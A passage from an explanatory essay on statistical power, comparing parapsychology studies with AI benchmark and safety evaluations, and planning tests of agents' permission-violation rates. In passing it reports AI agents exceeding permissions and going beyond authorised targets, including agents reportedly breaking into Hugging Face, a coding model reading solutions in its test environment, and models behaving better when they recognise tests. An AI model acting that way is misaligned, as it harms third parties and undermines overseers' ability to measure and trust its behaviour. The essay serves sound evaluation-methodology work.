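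They too blame low power for the many failures, and estimate median power at 11%. But their advice to run at least 320 trials for 80% power seems too optimistic, because telling 28.8% from 25% takes more than 800 trials, even with a one-sided test. A leak in one session out of 20 would produce the same 3.8-point difference.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, removes much of the freedom that Hyman complained about. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared parapsychology studies from a registry, which reviews each plan, to unregistered studies in the same journals. The data supported 16% of the preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% of those in the unregistered studies. Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. The 16%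 is still more than the about 5% expected by chance, although several hypotheses often came from one experiment and some registered studies never reported results.

One preregistered ganzfeld test succeeded. Watt's *Ganzfeld ESP research* reports 72 hits in 240 sessions, or 30% (one-sided p = 0.043). With one fewer hit, the result would not have been significant. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Caroline Watt*, an earlier test had given 22 hits in 60 sessions, and the two tests combined have a p-value of about 0.007. Both tested precognition, in which the target is chosen only after the receiver has described it, so cues such as fingerprints or whispers cannot explain the hits. A fault in the random selection or the data handling could, but Watt's team kept the data in triplicate and an independent check of the software found no bias. This is better evidence than most of the older experiments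 provide, but other laboratories need to confirm it.

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that 100 people had guessed the future position of erotic pictures on a screen correctly 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A much larger precognition test found no effect. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, pointed out that Bem had tried five kinds of picture and found an effect only for the erotic ones. When there is no real effect, five independent tests still give at least one significant result 23% of the time. They added that someone who could foresee roulette colours 53.1% of the time would bankrupt the casinos, since the house wins only 51.4% of such bets.

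The psychologist Zoltan Kekecs organised a repeat of Bem's experiment in many laboratories, with a plan for 14,000 to 60,000 guesses. In *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*, Gelman argues that a huge sample might find an effect of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.001, which is significant, but the effect might be −0.002 with other people in another setting. He says effects that small would be impossible to distinguish from leaks in the experiment. Kekecs replied that an experiment in which people guess the output of a good random number generator has very few possible leaks, apart from questionable research practices, which the project was designed to prevent.

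*Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two* reports that the guesses were no better than chance. This supports Kekecs on one point, because the large sample did not produce a spurious effect. Gelman's warning applies more strongly to experiments that are harder to control.

### Why believe in aspirin?

The effect in Honorton's automated experiments, measured by Cohen's h, was about three times as large as aspirin's effect on heart attacks. The statistician Joel Greenhouse, in another comment on Utts's article, said people accept the aspirin result partly because a biological mechanism explains it and partly because investigators could rule out other explanations. Utts replied that doctors use many medicines without knowing how they work.

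That is true, but a mechanism still affects which explanation of a result is more plausible. Bayarri and Berger calculated that, on reasonable assumptions, the automated results were 100 or 200 times as likely if telepathy exists as they were by chance. A leak that raised the hit rate by the same amount would make those results equally likely. Suppose someone initially gives a hidden leak one chance in ten and telepathy one in a million. The data multiply the odds of each, relative to chance, by the same factor, so a leak remains 100,000 times as probable as telepathy. Only an experiment that closes off the leak can change that ratio, not another 10,000 sessions in the same laboratory.

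Honorton's later experiments and the Physicians' Health Study both used randomisation and blinding. The aspirin result is more credible because researchers already knew how aspirin could work, and several large, independent clinical trials also found fewer heart attacks among people taking it.

### How settings change AI scores

Anyone evaluating an AI model has to choose a prompt, the software that runs the model and a company to host it, among other things. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, shows that some of these choices matter far more than others.

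On GPQA-Diamond, the science test with 198 questions, Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents this range as an effect of the configuration. But the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the settings at all. A single run at 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so a spread of 6 points is unremarkable. Here the mistake is to see a systematic effect in what may be chance. (The example is also dated, since Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated.)

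On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences this large are well above the roughly 4 points needed for significance on this benchmark, and several times the gains developers often announce.

Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparisons fairer, although a scaffold can still suit one model better than another. Epoch AI considers this approach usually good enough for comparing models. Testing a model with the best available product is a better way to find the most it can do, but a higher score may then be due to the product.

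The company that hosts an open model can matter even more. The Decoder reports that the model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do, so part of the gap reflects the hosts' reliability. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning effort setting for one model, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

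Smaller faults are easier to miss. For two of its models, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on the missing 23, and repeating the 477 tasks would not narrow that range.

### Four sources of small false differences

Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 97%, while a weaker model that has memorised the key scores 100%.

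Memorised answers can also come from training on the test questions, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Suppose an agent has memorised solutions to 25 of the 500 tasks and would otherwise have solved 15 of them. Memorisation raises its score by 2 points. With one run of each agent, this false gain would usually not be statistically significant. With nine runs each, the number that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for a real 2-point gain, it would be significant about four times in five, because repeated runs reduce the random variation in the average score but not the gain from memorisation.

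A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench after reading solutions in the test environment, which still contained the complete version history, including later fixes.

A biased AI judge can produce a significant difference between two equally good systems. If the judge picks one system 52% of the time because it is biased towards that system's style, an evaluator who runs 10,000 comparisons has a 98% chance of finding that system significantly better.

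A new model can look safer than an old one only because it recognises more tests. Suppose both models misbehave in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 35%, their measured rates are 3.6% and 2.6%. With 5,000 runs of each model, that difference has a p-value of about 0.004, although the new model is no safer in ordinary tasks. Test recognition is a real worry with models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

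### Checks that more trials cannot replace

Utts and Mosteller agreed that telepathy research would be useful even if telepathy does not exist, because it would test whether researchers can run an experiment with no effect in it and find none. If they cannot, nobody should trust the small effects they find elsewhere. AI evaluators can run the same check by entering one model twice, as "A" and "B", and putting both entries through the whole process. Only about one such comparison in 20 should be significant at the 5% threshold. If many more are, or if "A" keeps winning, something other than the model is affecting the scores.

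Comparing a model with itself to check for faults in the evaluation needs as much statistical power as comparing two different models. At scores near 80%, detecting a fault that creates a one-point gap takes about 12,600 questions, as many as detecting a real one-point difference. The check also misses faults that appear only when the models differ. A judge's bias towards one style won't show when both sets of answers have the same style, and if the model has memorised the answers, the scores for "A" and "B" are inflated equally.

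Randomisation keeps equipment faults from systematically favouring one model. If one of two servers lowers scores by 2 points, running all of model A's tasks there and all of model B's on the other gives B a false lead of 2 points. Assigning each task to a server at random lowers both models' scores by 1 point on average. Alternating the two models over the same days also helps, because a host may fix a bug halfway through. If a judge compares pairs of answers, showing it each pair in both orders cancels any preference for the answer that comes first.

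Graders should not know which system produced an answer, just as the physicians did not know who was taking aspirin. An AI judge may still recognise a system's style after names are removed. Comparing its grades with a sample of blind human grades can show whether it favours one system. An evaluator checking the answer key should also not know which model each correction would help. The evaluator can start with the questions on which the two models disagree, because only those affect the difference between their scores.

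Some settings have no correct value, and the best an evaluator can do is vary them. Suppose the gap between two models changes from one scaffold or prompt to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator spreads N questions evenly over k settings chosen at random, then

variance of the difference = variance of one question / N + variance between settings / k

The table gives the resulting standard error, in points, for two models that both score near 80%.

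| Settings tried | 2,000 questions in total | 200,000 questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Testing 16 settings with 2,000 questions in total gives a more precise estimate than testing one setting with 200,000. An evaluator who tests one setting with 200,000 questions and ignores the variation between settings would report a standard error of 0.09 points and call a lead of 0.2 points significant. That lead may be real for the setting tested, but it could easily be a deficit in any other.

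## How should an evaluation be planned and read when the difference is small?

Suppose an AI agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of its runs, and its developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 3% in a new model. At the 5% significance threshold, the sample-size formula gives about 3,800 runs of each model for 80% power and 5,100 for 90%. These numbers are only a starting point, because they assume that one percentage point is the right difference to look for and that every run is independent.

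### The smallest difference that matters

The developer should plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision to release the model. Suppose the new model will carry out a million tasks before its next update, and each violation costs about $50 to fix. A rise of one percentage point in the violation rate would mean 10,000 extra violations, costing about $500,000. If delaying the release for more training would also cost $500,000, the break-even point is a rise of about one percentage point.

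The answer depends heavily on the average cost of a violation. If it is $500, the break-even difference falls to a tenth of a percentage point, and distinguishing a 2% violation rate from 2.1% takes about 315,000 runs of each model. A developer in that position would do better to count the expensive violations separately or to restrict what the agent can do.

The difference found in a small pilot is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs. If the true failure rates are 2% for the old model and 3% for the new one, the difference measured in a pilot with 200 runs of each has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and nearly a third of such pilots will find no more failures in the new model than in the old one. Another pilot might find 4 failures in the old model and 10 in the new one, or 2% and 5%. The formula then gives only about 585 runs per model, which have 19% power to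 detect the real difference.

Pilots are better for finding broken scenarios and learning what a run costs. They can also give a rough idea of the noise, but that estimate may be poor too. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many times to repeat a prompt when auditing the brands that language models recommend. The rule is to take four times the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between prompts. For 150 answers to five versions of one question, the data were consistent with anything from about 18 runs per prompt to no number being enough, and Żatuchin concludes that they do not settle the number. (An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, which Żatuchin withdrew because they rested on synthetic data.)

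### Adjusting for scenarios

Few developers have 3,800 different scenarios, so they run each scenario they have several times. Runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, and *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect to get an effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the plan needs about 7,300 runs per model instead of 3,800.

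Testing both models on the same scenarios recovers most of the loss, provided they tend to fail in the same ones. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between their failure rates across scenarios.

| Runs per scenario | Runs per model, separate scenarios | Runs per model, shared scenarios | Shared scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 5,400 | 3,900 | 770 |
| 10 | 7,300 | 4,300 | 430 |
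| 20 | 11,100 | 5,100 | 250 |

Running each model ten times on each of 430 shared scenarios seems sensible, since writing 3,000 more scenarios would probably cost more than running each model 800 more times. For 90% power, the developer needs about 570 scenarios.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Both correlations in that plan are guesses, and a simulation can test how much the plan depends on them. The developer writes a short program that generates a failure rate for each model on each scenario, simulates ten results from each rate and applies the planned test. The share of significant results over a few thousand repeats is the power, or the false-positive rate if the program gives the two models equal average rates.

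Suppose the new model behaves like the old one except for a new fault that adds 50 percentage points to the failure rate in 2% of scenarios. The overall failure rate is still 3%, but the extra failures now come from about nine scenarios, and power drops from 80% to about 60%. Restoring power to 80% takes about 700 scenarios. Such a fault is quite plausible in a new model, so a cautious developer might plan for it.

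Simulation can also show whether confidence intervals are too narrow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) explains that with three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval is just the range from the lowest score to the highest. If scores scatter symmetrically around the true value, that range contains it only 75% of the time. The problem was less severe in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), where 465 test items shared 50 earlier conversations. In a simulation with the same structure, the paper's clustered intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

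### Writing the analysis down first

Before the first run, the developer should write down what counts as a violation, who or what grades it, how to treat runs that crash, and which test to use. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* specified in advance that a run without a valid reply would count as finding nothing. It also put its two main questions in order and tested the second only if the first test succeeded, which avoids a correction for multiple testing.

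An evaluation also needs a rule for interpreting secondary comparisons. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) made 16 comparisons in its main study, which lowered its significance threshold to about 0.3%. The paper describes a result as a direction rather than a finding when only an uncorrected interval supports it.

The plan should also tie each possible result to an action. With the planned sample, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the measured difference. The developer could release the model if the measured worsening is below 0.3 points, since the interval would then exclude a worsening of one point. The developer could hold the model back if the measured worsening is above 0.7 points, since the interval would then exclude zero. A measured worsening between 0.3 and 0.7 points would leave the decision open.

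| True worsening (points) | Release | Undecided | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 1 | 3% | 17% | 80% |

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) checks its decision rule by running 2,000 simulated audits in each setting and counting the correct, incorrect and inconclusive conclusions. The developer also needs to plan what to do if the real result is inconclusive. If the plan is to run more scenarios, the developer has to adjust the thresholds to account for checking the results twice.

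### If the budget allows a tenth of the runs

With 380 independent runs of each model, the power to detect the one-point difference is only 14%. A measured difference must reach about 2.2 points to be significant, so a significant result would, on average, show a difference nearly three times the true one. Such a test can reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate is at least about 6%.

The developer can learn much more from 380 runs by choosing scenarios in which violations are common. If the old model fails 20% of the time in the hardest scenarios and the new one still fails 1.5 times as often, or 30% of the time, detecting the difference takes only about 290 runs per model. However, the result applies only to the hard scenarios, and the same ratio may not hold in ordinary use.

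Another option is to accept more false alarms. With a one-sided threshold of 20%, the chance of detecting the one-point rise increases to about 52%. In either case, somebody should read the records of the failures, of which there will be about 19, because one that reveals a new kind of fault may matter more than the difference in rates.

### Reading a published comparison

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a new safety test. The test draws on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

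The comparison consists of two percentages without counts, but a reader can work out the minimum number of runs. No fraction with a denominator below 21 rounds to 48%, so if the figure is a simple share of runs, there were at least 21. Ten failures in 21 runs against none in 21 gives an exact p-value of about 0.0005. If the runs were independent, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, even if there were only 21 runs on each side.

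The 0% is much less certain. After 21 runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 13%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%. With more than 200 runs, "0%" might be one failure rounded down.

If OpenAI ran ten tasks 100 times each and the intraclass correlation was 0.7, those 1,000 runs would count as only about 14 independent runs for generalising to other tasks. Whether both models attempted the same tasks matters little here, because the gap is so large.

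OpenAI calls this one of the ways it tests the model's judgement, so it may have picked the most striking result from several tests. Even so, a p-value of 0.0005 would still be significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for about 100 tests.

The phrase about safeguards applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra had safeguards during the test, they may account for part of the improvement. Another part could come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that such recognition limits what the alignment evaluations can show.

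A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the two models behaved differently on this test, but not that GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is below 1%. Missing counts are a much bigger problem when the difference is small. If a developer reported failure rates of 2% and 3%, one model could have failed once in 58 runs and the other twice in 58 runs.

### What the guidance asks for

The main American guidance on reporting such results is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations and still appears to be a draft. NIST announced the initial draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. In November 2026, it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* that it will take comments on a separate draft about uplift studies until 22 February.

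According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the AI 800-2 draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to limit their claims to what a benchmark covers. The draft also separates prediction noise from data noise, according to Princeton University's comment on it, and warns that the analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, which would let readers do a paired comparison themselves.

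The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University use five runs per task in their own work and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, so its developer can fix those failures, while the other fails unpredictably. In the worked plan, five runs per scenario take only about 10% more runs in total than one run per scenario when both models share the scenarios.

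Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union have since published advice that builds on AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends power analysis and tells evaluators to balance the number of questions and runs against their budget. But it excludes tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover how to interpret OpenAI's comparison, or the plan to compare violation rates of 2% and 3%, which tests how likely an agent is to commit a violation.

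Developers' reports follow parts of this advice. OpenAI's comparison names an important test condition but omits the counts and intervals that would show how precise the 0% is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a public list of corrections. According to one, the card had described a grading change that was not yet in place for the published scores. Such corrections are valuable because an undisclosed grading change can easily create a difference of a few points.

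System cards also summarise many tests in a few words. Anthropic writes in a later card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "meet or exceed" the cybersecurity performance of Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether "meet" means that the confidence interval for the difference in performance was narrow and around zero, or that any difference was too small for the test to detect.

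### Which threshold?

The worked plan uses the 5% threshold, but statisticians have long disagreed about whether to keep it. The table shows what four positions would mean for the plan, assuming independent runs.

| Approach | Runs per model | Measured worsening at which the developer holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 5% | 3,800 | 0.7 points |
| Lower it to 0.5% | 6,500 | 0.8 points |
| Report an interval of ±0.5 points | 7,500 | No fixed line |
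| Minimise expected cost | 1,200 | 1.4 points |

The best argument for keeping the 5% threshold is practical. The rule is well known, its false-positive rate is fixed in advance, and a developer who dislikes the result cannot bargain over the standard afterwards. But a stricter threshold would have the same advantages, so this is more an argument for having a fixed threshold than for setting it at 5%.

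People who favour a 0.5% threshold point out that a result just below 5% is weak evidence. Suppose one comparison in ten has a real one-point difference. Among 1,000 comparisons with 80% power, the 5% threshold gives 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the significant results are false. With the same power, the 0.5% threshold reduces that to about 5%. But a developer who stays at 3,800 runs would then miss half of the real differences instead of a fifth. That makes the 0.5% threshold a bad choice for a test meant to catch a more dangerous model. It makes more sense when a developer wants to advertise that a new model is safer.

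Others would drop the significance threshold and report the estimate with its interval. If the measured worsening is 0.8 points, the planned sample gives an interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. The interval is more useful than the word "significant" because readers who disagree about how much harm is acceptable can apply their own limits. The developer would then choose the sample size for precision, and an interval of ±0.5 points takes about 7,500 runs. But somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and any rule that bases that decision on the interval also sets a threshold.

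A Bayesian analysis makes that decision directly, by choosing the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose past updates changed the violation rate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of one point. Before the test, the developer would release the model. The test is worth paying for only because it might change that decision, and its value can be calculated:

expected worsening = measured worsening × 1 / (1 + SE²)

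Here SE is the standard error in points, and the 1s come from the standard deviation of past updates. With 3,800 runs of each model, SE² is about 0.13, so the developer should hold the model back if the measured worsening exceeds 1.13 points. By improving this decision, the test saves about $35,000 on average. At $5 per run, it costs $38,000, so it is not worth running at that size. The best size is about 1,200 runs per model, which gives only 35% power in the usual sense.

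Low power is acceptable in this calculation because a mistake near the break-even point does little harm. But the best number of runs depends heavily on the stakes. If the agent will do ten times as many tasks, and the loss from holding it back is also ten times as large, the best number rises to about 5,000 runs per model, close to what is usually planned for 90% power.

The weakness of this approach is that its answer depends on costs, harms and expectations that outsiders cannot easily check. The developer bears the whole cost of a delay but perhaps only part of the harm from violations, so it has an incentive to underestimate the harm. If the developer published its assumptions before the test, others could at least recalculate the decision with their own.
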